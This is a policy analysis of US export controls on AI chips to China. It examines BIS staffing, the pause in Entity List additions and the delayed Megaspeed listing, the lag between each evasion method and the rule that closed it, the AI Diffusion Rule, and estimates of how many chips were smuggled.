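### What prosecutors and the committee need

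Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant knowingly broke the law. The committee's standard is much lower, so there can be enough evidence for a listing long before there is enough for a conviction. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Russia audit. It had closed seven of the 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus that it opened in the period the auditors studied. Waiting for investigators to finish would add years to the committee's decision lag.

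Commerce chairs the committee but has only one vote. Removing a company from the list, unlike adding one, takes a unanimous vote, as the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in a September 2025 rule. Any department can therefore block a removal, which gives members some reason to be careful about adding a company.

Members also need to see the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how BIS shares information with the departments of Defense, Energy and State when they review licence applications. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a classified site that few people in those departments can open, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a dispute process that would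 let them see more information. GAO did not examine listings, but the same departments sit on the listing committee, so they may have similar trouble there.

Publication is quick by comparison. The Megaspeed listing took effect two days before it formally appeared in the Federal Register.

### How much is a shortage of staff to blame?

BIS is small for the job it has. Peters told the House hearing that its funding in fiscal 2025 was about $191 million, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said there that it had only 11 export control officers abroad. Individual officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have no assigned officer, according to the findings of a 2025 House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, according to BIS's annual report. If there were 11 of them all year,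 they averaged roughly 147 checks each, or nearly three a week. All but 54 of the year's checks were on goods that had already shipped.

BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification after shipment in fiscal 2024, about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Doubling the number of officers would still leave almost every shipment unchecked, so how analysts choose which ones to inspect matters a great deal.

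The CyberScoop opinion piece *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) contrasts the $122 million the government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro-linked case. This comparison is a poor guide to how much money would be enough, because an inspection costs about the same whether the servers are worth $1 million or $500 million.

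BIS's enforcement staff has grown roughly in line with its workload. Funded enforcement posts rose 44 percent, from 171 in fiscal 2013 to 247 in 2024, according to GAO, while annual end-use checks rose 46 percent between 2013 and 2023. More than half of the posts BIS gained over the period went to a new office that deals with foreign threats to American communications technology, which is separate from export controls. About 9 percent of posts were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, so it could not show how many people it needed.

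BIS's current staffing is harder to determine. Senior staff left in February 2025, and an unnamed source blamed a staff shortage for delays to a planned chip rule, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. That figure is not specific to BIS, which reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work, including more licence reviews and more enforcement at home and abroad. BIS received $117 million for defence-related work in 2024, about half that amount.

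More staff would probably shorten the wait for an inspection and clear the backlog of unfinished checks, but would do less to speed up the final decision. The committee added 463 names to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023, more than one a day on average, so it can work quickly when its members want it to.

### Waiting on purpose

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to leave a suspected channel alone for a while. A listing is public, so it warns the buyer and everyone the buyer deals with, who can then destroy records, move hardware or start trading under another company's name. By watching a few more shipments, investigators may also find the financiers and final customers, who could otherwise set up a replacement channel within weeks.

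The drawback is that chips keep moving unless somebody quietly stops them. In the Supermicro-linked case, BIS asked for a hold on shipments and prosecutors still obtained an indictment seven months later, which suggests that a quiet stop can work. The buyer presumably noticed that its servers had stopped arriving, but it did not learn from a public list what the government knew.

After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS could similarly have sent a private notice to each remaining server supplier it knew of, saying that sales to Megaspeed now needed a licence. There is no public sign that it did, though these notices are not normally published.

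Secrecy also became a weaker reason to wait. Megaspeed knew of the government's interest from the June 2025 inspection. In October the New York Times reported that US authorities were investigating the company. That month Senator Tom Cotton, apparently unaware that Commerce had opened an investigation a year or so earlier, asked the department in a public letter to start one. After that, Megaspeed would have learned very little from a listing. Prosecutors may still have wanted to trace its customers and suppliers, but they have not said so.

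### The pause in listings

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. After 9 October 2025 it added none for more than 13 months, a gap that by June 2026 was already the longest since 2008. At the earlier pace, it would have added names 11 times in those months.

The pause followed a trade truce with China. In September 2025, BIS issued its rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties, and China retaliated. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October, Commerce suspended the rule and paused export control actions affecting China. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, the administration held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as national security risks,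 including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The best evidence that the pause was a matter of policy is that officials had apparently flagged more than 100 companies before the process stopped. If BIS had only lacked staff, fewer companies would probably have reached the point of a decision. The federal government shutdown in late 2025 lasted 43 days, so it can explain only a small part of the gap.

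Limited capacity may have played some part earlier in the year, though. BIS added 142 names in 2025, all before the pause, and even over nine months that is well below the 2023 pace. The departures of senior staff that February and the new administration's review of its priorities could also have contributed.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports an 18-month gap in additions. That cannot be right, because BIS's record shows additions in September 2025.

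A government can reasonably decide that a truce is worth more than a few listings, but the harm from that decision builds up. Suspected companies keep buying, and prosecutors lose some future cases because there is no listing to violate. According to Koren and Spicher, six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 stemmed from Entity List violations.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Warren's letter cites reports that BIS refused to add the companies and another report that the administration "blocked" BIS from adding them. If the administration blocked BIS, pressing the agency to work faster would have achieved little.

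### Who delayed the Megaspeed listing?

Three accounts of the delay came out within a few days in November 2026, before BIS had listed the company.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke first, saying on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured a listing for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said (The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). He added that the deputy Treasury secretary had been "pushing this for months" (the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). He also said the government already had all the legal powers it needed.

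Two days later Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, and wrote that the department had suspended its investigation. She also argued that the government's 25 percent fee on certain Nvidia chips sold to China gives it "a perverse financial incentive" to approve exports, according to the Hindustan Times. The fee applies to approved sales to China, so it is at most indirect evidence about why Commerce did not list a company in Singapore.

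Commerce responded in its joint statement with the Justice Department, which described the course of the investigation to correct what the two departments called inaccurate reporting. Their account shows that Commerce had been investigating since 2024, longer than its critics knew, but they did not explain why the company remained free to buy. They also gave no date for the handover to Justice and, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out, did not mention the Entity List.

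#### Could the other departments have outvoted Commerce?

Under the committee's rules, the agencies that favored listing Megaspeed might have had enough votes to do it over Commerce's objection. The Treasury sits on the committee only in some cases, and the Trade Representative has no seat. If the Treasury took part, State, Defense and the Treasury had three of the five votes, which was enough. Otherwise State and Defense had two of four and needed Energy, whose position is not public.

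IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*, summarising a New York Times report, says that other agencies proposed listing Megaspeed and that Commerce did not act. If this was a formal proposal, it started the committee's 30-day deadline, so either every member agreed to postpone the vote or the committee was not following its own rules. If the other agencies only argued for a listing in meetings, the 30 days never began, and those agencies are partly responsible for not forcing a vote. Warren had asked in July whether the committee was meeting regularly.

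A formal vote might not have settled the matter, because Commerce could have appealed it all the way to the President. The administration was reportedly holding back more than 100 other listings at the time.

#### Which causes fit which months?

The delay probably had different causes at different times. In the first 5 to 18 months, from the opening of the investigation to the June 2025 inspection, BIS was still adding names to the Entity List, so the truce cannot explain that part of the delay. Slow record searches and too few investigators might explain it, or the evidence may have taken that long to gather.

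The next four months or so, from the inspection to the last additions before the pause, are harder to explain. Nvidia had stopped selling, and BIS published new listings in September. In August, Nvidia's general counsel asked BIS investigators for a meeting, saying that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted it. The investigators refused. Some feared the contact could compromise the case because they had not ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject, according to IBTimes UK. Kessler told them to follow the regulations. Business Today reports that BIS staff also had to route requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company.

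The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its Megaspeed investigation and took over the case. Business Today dates the request to late 2025. There is no proof that Nvidia's approach caused this, and a person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that the handover was unusual because Commerce could have restricted Megaspeed administratively in the meantime. Megaspeed's Malaysian imports in November 2025, around the time of the pause, included at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

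The last stretch, from 9 October 2025 to the listing on 23 November 2026, makes up two-fifths to three-fifths of the decision lag and coincides almost exactly with the general pause in listings. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* cites unnamed sources who say that White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick to act against Megaspeed in the fall of 2025, and that he resisted for fear of escalating the trade war. Commerce denies one part of that account, a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick in the White House Situation Room.

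Policy was most likely the main cause of this last delay. BIS listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent's public complaint. It is unlikely to have hired the missing staff or gathered decisive new evidence in that time. The criminal investigation was still open, so that did not rule out a listing either. The paperwork may have been ready for months. But the Justice Department may have wanted BIS to wait, then dropped its objection once the case was widely reported.

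#### What if the evidence was weak?

Commerce may also have hesitated because it was not convinced that Megaspeed should be listed. Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of violations (Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*). If the June 2025 check found none, officials could have honestly doubted the case for a listing. The government has not published the result. However, Business Today reports that BIS had enough evidence to proceed.

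Even a check that found nothing wrong would not settle whether chips had gone to China. A check can cover only the hardware on site that day, and prosecutors in the Supermicro-linked case allege that the defendants deceived a BIS officer during one. The Singaporean investigation has not resolved the question either. Megaspeed says the investigation ended earlier in 2026 without action against the company, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that it would continue.

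The dispute may extend well beyond one company. Four unnamed people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and one put the number at 50 or 60. Frustrated investigators reportedly passed leads to the FBI. One former law enforcement official said the Supermicro case was one of these and had begun as a Commerce investigation. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations of interference "completely false". If the sources are right, some delays that seem to come from having too few investigators happened because investigators lacked permission to proceed, and a larger budget alone would not have moved those cases along.

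The committee's records could narrow the disagreement by showing whether any department formally proposed listing Megaspeed, when, and who agreed to wait. The Justice Department's request to Commerce could also help, because it would show whether the department asked for a pause only in the investigation or also in any listing. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, promised to establish "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

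## Why new rules describe the last evasion

An Entity List entry stops sales to one buyer, while a rule or a piece of guidance should close a method of evasion to everyone. The rule lag is the time from a method's first known use until a rule or guidance closes it. Buyers in China have relied on six main methods since October 2022. BIS responded to one of them within about three months of its discovery and to another only after more than three years.

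| Method | First known use | Official answer | Rule lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips redesigned to fit the 2022 limits | October 2022 | New limits, in effect 17 November 2023 | About 13 months |
| The H20, designed to fit the 2023 limits | Early 2024 | Notice to Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | About 14 months |
| Chips made in Taiwan for Huawei through an intermediary | Not public; discovered October 2024 | Foundry rule, published 16 January 2025 | Unknown; about 3 months from discovery |
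| Resale through third countries | October 2022 (alleged) | Guidance, 13 May 2025 | About 31 months |
| Purchases by Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | By October 2023 | Rule in effect 17 November 2023, restated 31 May 2026 | At most 13 months |
| Remote access to chips abroad | By October 2023 | Rule in effect 19 November 2026 | At least 37 months |

"Evasion" is a loose word for some of these methods. Nvidia broke no law by designing chips just outside the limits, and BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. Legal or not, each method gave Chinese companies computing power that the controls were meant to deny them.

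The choice of date can also change the measured lag by weeks. BIS (2026) announced its remote-access rule on 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency filed the text for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The table uses the effective date for the rules that changed the limits or added a licence requirement, because that is when sellers had to change what they did.

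### Chips built to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. One limit was on calculating speed, the measure behind today's threshold of 4,800. The other was on the speed of data exchange with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first and exactly met the second. Nvidia cut the data exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the calculating speed unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

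The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to an Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022), so the workaround existed before BIS published the rule on 7 October. Nvidia could start early because the government had told it in August that the A100 needed a licence, and the company's securities filing at the time described limits on both speeds. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way and called the result the H800.

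BIS responded with a new rule on 17 October 2023, writing that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models. The rule replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the originals, so the new limits covered both, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) described the rule as closing the loophole that Nvidia had found. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately rather than from the rule's effective date, which shortened the lag by more than three weeks for the most important seller.

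The 2023 rule also had a lower tier for less powerful data-centre chips. This tier covers chips with a performance score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about 2,370 and has a density of about 2.9. It is roughly 30 points below the score threshold in the first test and 0.3 below the density threshold in the second.

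The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculating but had faster memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 was good at that work. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed. Trade publications described the chip before the new limits took effect, and distributors in China were taking orders by early February 2024.

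On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia's securities filing says the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two, so the notice in effect described the H20. In July the administration said it would license sales of the chip, so the original restriction lasted about three months. BIS did not write a memory-bandwidth limit into its licensing policy for processors until its January 2026 rule, which loosened the policy on stronger chips.

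### The foundry rule

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the largest foundry, a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules had barred it from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC-made silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

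Regulators responded quickly. In November the Commerce Department told TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List and issued a rule for all foundries. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. A foundry therefore no longer has to discover that a customer has lied before it refuses an order.

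BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the rule as a response to public requests for due-diligence procedures. The timing suggests that the Huawei discovery mattered at least as much. Officials had physical evidence and only a handful of companies to regulate. Even so, the rule came three months after the discovery, and the chips had already been manufactured, packaged and built into a Huawei product before anyone opened one.

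BIS had to address the subject again 22 months later, in a November 2026 rule that leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. Holland & Knight warns that designers in some friendly countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

### Third countries and foreign subsidiaries

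The third-country route is about as old as the controls. Prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, the California company whose channel apparently ran for almost three years, sent its shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 countries, partly to "impair diversion channels through third countries", but it did not include Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

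The May 2025 guidance, which listed red flags, was the first official response to address resale through those three countries. But under guidance alone, a sale is lawful unless the seller has reason to know the chips will be diverted. If the lag is measured to the licence requirement of 19 November 2026 instead, it is about 49 months, nearly as long as the controls have been in force.

BIS restricted sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries early, but then left sellers unsure whether the restriction still applied. In its October 2023 rule, the agency cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries abroad. The rule required a licence for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located.

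In January 2025 BIS folded this requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. The ban on unlicensed sales to subsidiaries was older than the scheme but now sat in the same section of the regulations, and some sellers wondered whether it still applied. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes the confusion as industry-wide. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that the requirement had applied all along.

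The May 2026 guidance was not a new rule, although some coverage treated it as one. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw it as more of a clarification. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had existed. The same article refers to an 18-month enforcement gap, but by the official dates, the clarification came about 16 months after the requirement moved and a little over 12 months after the announcement that caused the doubt.

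The number of chips sold in that time is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeats an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, which comes from one source who spoke to the South China Morning Post. If the estimate is roughly right, the requirement was legally in force but did little for a year because sellers did not know it applied. The guidance left those sales in place, letting legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

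### Renting instead of buying

BIS also knew about remote access in 2023. In the passage that mentioned subsidiaries, it also mentioned Chinese companies "accessing and operating datacenters" outside China, and it asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules, including a duty to identify their customers. It then took 37 months to impose a licence requirement written specifically for remote access.

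In May 2025 BIS took a weaker step, warning that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning did not cover ordinary commercial renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips in these years, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China.

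The November 2026 rule adds up the computing power of linked sites, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting its capacity between two buildings. National Law Review calculates that four of Nvidia's current GB300 racks, with 72 processors each, are enough to exceed the limit. An operator that imported its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence when it later rents them to Chinese customers. The requirement does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported. The rule also exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement.

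BIS also now says that its 2023 rule, which restricted sales "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, always covered chips in a foreign data centre if such a company used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. WilmerHale point out that the agency had previously supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

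If BIS is right, the lag for those large users falls from at least 37 months to at most 13. But the later date is the useful one for judging enforcement, because a restriction that sellers do not recognise, and that BIS itself seemed to contradict in its cloud computing advice, cannot have stopped much.

### Why the answer comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can change its course easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call the gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply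 if they turned out to be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

Remote access fits well with the part of Collingridge's dilemma that says a technology is hard to control once it is established. A BIS rule in 2023 would have disturbed a fairly small business. By November 2026, BIS faced a regional industry with buildings, power contracts and Chinese tenants, and it gave existing operators 90 days to obtain a licence. The other part of the dilemma, that a technology's problems are hard to foresee early on, fits badly because BIS had already described this problem in 2023.

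The economist Edward Kane's work on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s may be a closer match. When regulators capped the interest that banks could pay, savers moved to money-market funds that the caps did not cover, and regulators then had to respond to the funds. Kane called this cycle of rule, avoidance and new rule a "regulatory dialectic", and argued that the regulated side usually moves faster. The A800 was in production before the rule it complied with was public, and descriptions of the H20 appeared within about a month of the next rule. Regulators took 13 and 14 months to respond.

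New rules describe the last evasion partly because officials want documented harm before they restrict a trade. The law does not strictly require this, since BIS can put a rule into force before taking comments, as it did in each round of the chip controls. But the rules also affect other departments, Congress and foreign governments, which find real cases more persuasive than hypothetical ones. In 2023 BIS justified its changes by citing press reports, public comments and intelligence, all of which describe past events.

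Those reports also determine which problems officials see. Officials are more likely to notice a chip that a laboratory has taken apart than small consignments leaving a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur. A rule will not address a method that nobody has detected unless somebody at BIS thinks of it. This can make a rule too narrow as well as late. For example, the limits in the April 2025 notice to Nvidia came from one product.

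Companies also resist restrictions aimed at problems that have not yet occurred. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the chip provisions of its October 2022 rule, raising 78 topics. One commenter argued that exporters' compliance programmes should reduce the need for more controls. BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", so they do not help against conduct that the rules do not yet cover. But companies' objections are not always self-serving. They know the supply chain better than officials do, and BIS rewrote its performance formula after they showed that the original was ambiguous.

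Disagreement within the government can delay a rule even when the facts are known. The announcement of the remote-access rule describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for BIS to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, much of the 37 months had little to do with learning about the evasion.

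Once a rule appears, buyers look for another way to get chips. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. Nvidia's B200, a far more powerful chip that was never legal to sell there without a licence, was especially popular. Losing a lawful chip may have pushed some buyers towards smuggled ones, but the figure does not prove this, because there is no matching figure for the three months before and the B200 was only then becoming widely available. Some of those sales would probably have happened anyway. Still, restricting the H20 did not shut off the supply of better chips.

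### Buying before the deadline

Buyers who expect a rule can stockpile before it takes effect, which temporarily increases the trade it is meant to restrict. Chinese chip designers, for example, depended on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's version since early that year because they expected US restrictions. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from the product in the first half of 2024. The controls arrived on 2 December, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Although the law didn't require anyone to notify buyers, they had learned of the likely controls from rumours and press reports most of a year earlier.

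The official deadline in the Supermicro-linked case was 15 May 2025, when companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports to Thailand. Prosecutors allege that messages in the case urged shipment before 13 May. Somebody may have counted from the wrong day, because 13 May was 120 days after BIS released the rule, while the legal deadline was 120 days after its publication. The alleged diversion of at least $510 million of servers happened in the weeks just before. The deadline sped up the alleged shipments but never took effect, because BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

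Early buying also weakens a rule after it takes effect. Suppose a company diverts 1,000 chips a month, and BIS gives four months' notice of a rule that will stop it completely. If the company doubles its purchases during those months, it enters the restricted period with 4,000 spare chips, enough for another four months at the old rate. It would not run short of chips until eight months after the announcement. Real buyers have limited money and supply, so the effect will often be smaller, but an outsider who looks only at the effective date will miss it.

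BIS understands the trade-off. In 2023 it agreed with companies that a longer delay helps them comply, but because of the risk of stockpiling it settled on 30 days for most of the new provisions. Practice has varied a good deal since the beginning:

| Rule | Time from public release to effect |
|---|---|
| October 2022 limits | None to two weeks, in stages |
| October 2023 limits | 31 days for most provisions |
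| December 2024 memory and equipment controls | None, with compliance delayed to 31 December for some controls |
| January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule | Immediate effect, but about four months before most compliance |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | 3 days |

The first row comes from Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), and the compliance date in the third row comes from *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The latest rule gave chip buyers very little time, apart from 30 days to finish deliveries already on their way. Data centres with Chinese customers have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to keep serving them. Those customers can hardly stockpile rented computing time, though they could bring forward a large training run.

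Because of the short notice, any mistake in the rule will affect lawful trade before anyone can correct it. Companies had three days to absorb the 132-page text, according to National Law Review, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027 on restrictions that are already in force. That risk is probably worth taking for a product that buyers can hoard, but less clearly so for the foundries' paperwork, where there is nothing to hoard.

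### Rules written ahead of the evasion

The six episodes make the government look more backward-looking than it is, because they include only methods that someone used. A rule that closes a method before anyone uses it produces no episode. A fair test has to look for such rules separately.

The performance threshold is the best example. BIS set it at 4,800 in 2022, when the A100 was the standard chip for training AI. Nvidia's B200, announced in March 2024, scores about 36,000, and the later B300 about 54,000. Officials did not have to anticipate either chip, and both needed a licence for China from the first day of sale, so the rule lag for chips that are simply faster is zero.

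BIS added the density test because it had worked out from its own rule that several small chips could stand in for one restricted chip, apparently without waiting for a company to try it. But it did not anticipate a chip like the H20, which has modest calculating speed and very fast memory.

Thresholds can get ahead of evasion, but they need updating, because a fixed number catches more ordinary products as technology improves. By late 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card already scored above 4,800, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China within weeks of the new rule taking effect. BIS exempted weaker chips not meant for data centres so that the control would not gradually spread to them, and said that it might need to revise the limits over time.

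Ownership rules are another way to act in advance. The suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed parties would have applied to future subsidiaries without BIS having to find and name them. It was in force for only about six weeks from 29 September 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. It required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions, rather than targeting the countries diverters were using. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions on chips for their own use. Most other countries had a national allocation, and large data-centre operators could obtain approved status if they met security conditions.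 Small orders needed no licence, up to a total performance of 26.9 million per customer each year, or about 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's count. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most capable closed AI models.

The case for the rule is that BIS did not have to guess the next route. A diverter who left Singapore for Thailand, or Thailand for Brazil, would have faced the same requirement. If BIS had enforced it from 15 May 2025, sellers would have needed permission for large shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand 18 months earlier than they did. The exception for small orders would have covered about 500 GB300 processors a year, compared with at least 17,544 that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025 alone.

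However, requiring permission would not necessarily have prevented the sale. Megaspeed had a real data centre, and BIS might have granted it a licence or approved status. Smugglers who lie about the destination can also lie on an application. The rule would still have forced officials to look at the buyer before the chips left.

SIA (2025), the trade association of American chip companies, told BIS that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and rested on inaccurate data. BIS had said the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. SIA replied that it put country quotas on mainstream products regardless of their use, including consumer products and older chips already installed by customers. Foreign governments, including allies, also disliked the cap on how much computing power they could buy.

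These objections have some force. The rule burdened thousands of honest buyers to catch an unknown number of dishonest ones, and it was based mostly on a forecast. If restricted countries had turned to Chinese suppliers, the United States would have lost both the sales and the ability to see where the chips went. But the exemption for small orders was generous, and a government worried about the country limits could have dropped them and kept the licence requirement.

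On 13 May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the entire AI Diffusion Rule, but most of the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the Trump administration said on 13 May that the rule stifled innovation, was overly complex and damaged diplomatic relations. That account and several others describe the rule as rescinded on that day. Leaving an unenforced rule in the regulations caused the confusion over subsidiaries, and the promised replacement took 18 months.

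The replacement rule restored some of what BIS had abandoned, but on the basis of evidence. BIS kept the provision that extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad, whatever their destination. The new limit on remote access is less than half the old allowance for small orders, although the two measure different things. BIS also brought back licence requirements for five countries where it saw a heightened risk of diversion, and said that it might add more. The five include Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven companies that BIS listed four days later are based. Diverters can see that most of the neighbouring countries are not among the five.

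## What a month of delay costs and how hardware generations set the deadline

The harm from a slow response depends mostly on how many chips are smuggled in the meantime, and nobody has counted them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has the most detailed estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit compares chips of different generations to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. Smuggled chips supplied about a third of the AI computing power in China if the median is right, and most of it if the top of the range is right.

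### Estimating the trade from both ends

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then find a buyer in China. Epoch made one estimate from each end.

Epoch listed public allegations of diverted shipments in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro-linked case accounts for half of that computing power and Megaspeed for two-fifths, so the total depends heavily on two sets of unproven allegations. Epoch then lowers the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected diversion.

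Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro-linked servers went to China, along with between none and all of the 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. A rough hand calculation that takes the midpoints and adds 30,000 for the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch treats such reporting as about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the figure to about 150,000. It also assumes that only a quarter of diversion comes to light, which raises the total to about 610,000. Epoch's simulations draw each input at random many times instead of using midpoints, and give a median of 530,000. Nvidia says it has since located some of the missing Megaspeed hardware. If all of it has been found, the hand calculation falls to about 435,000.

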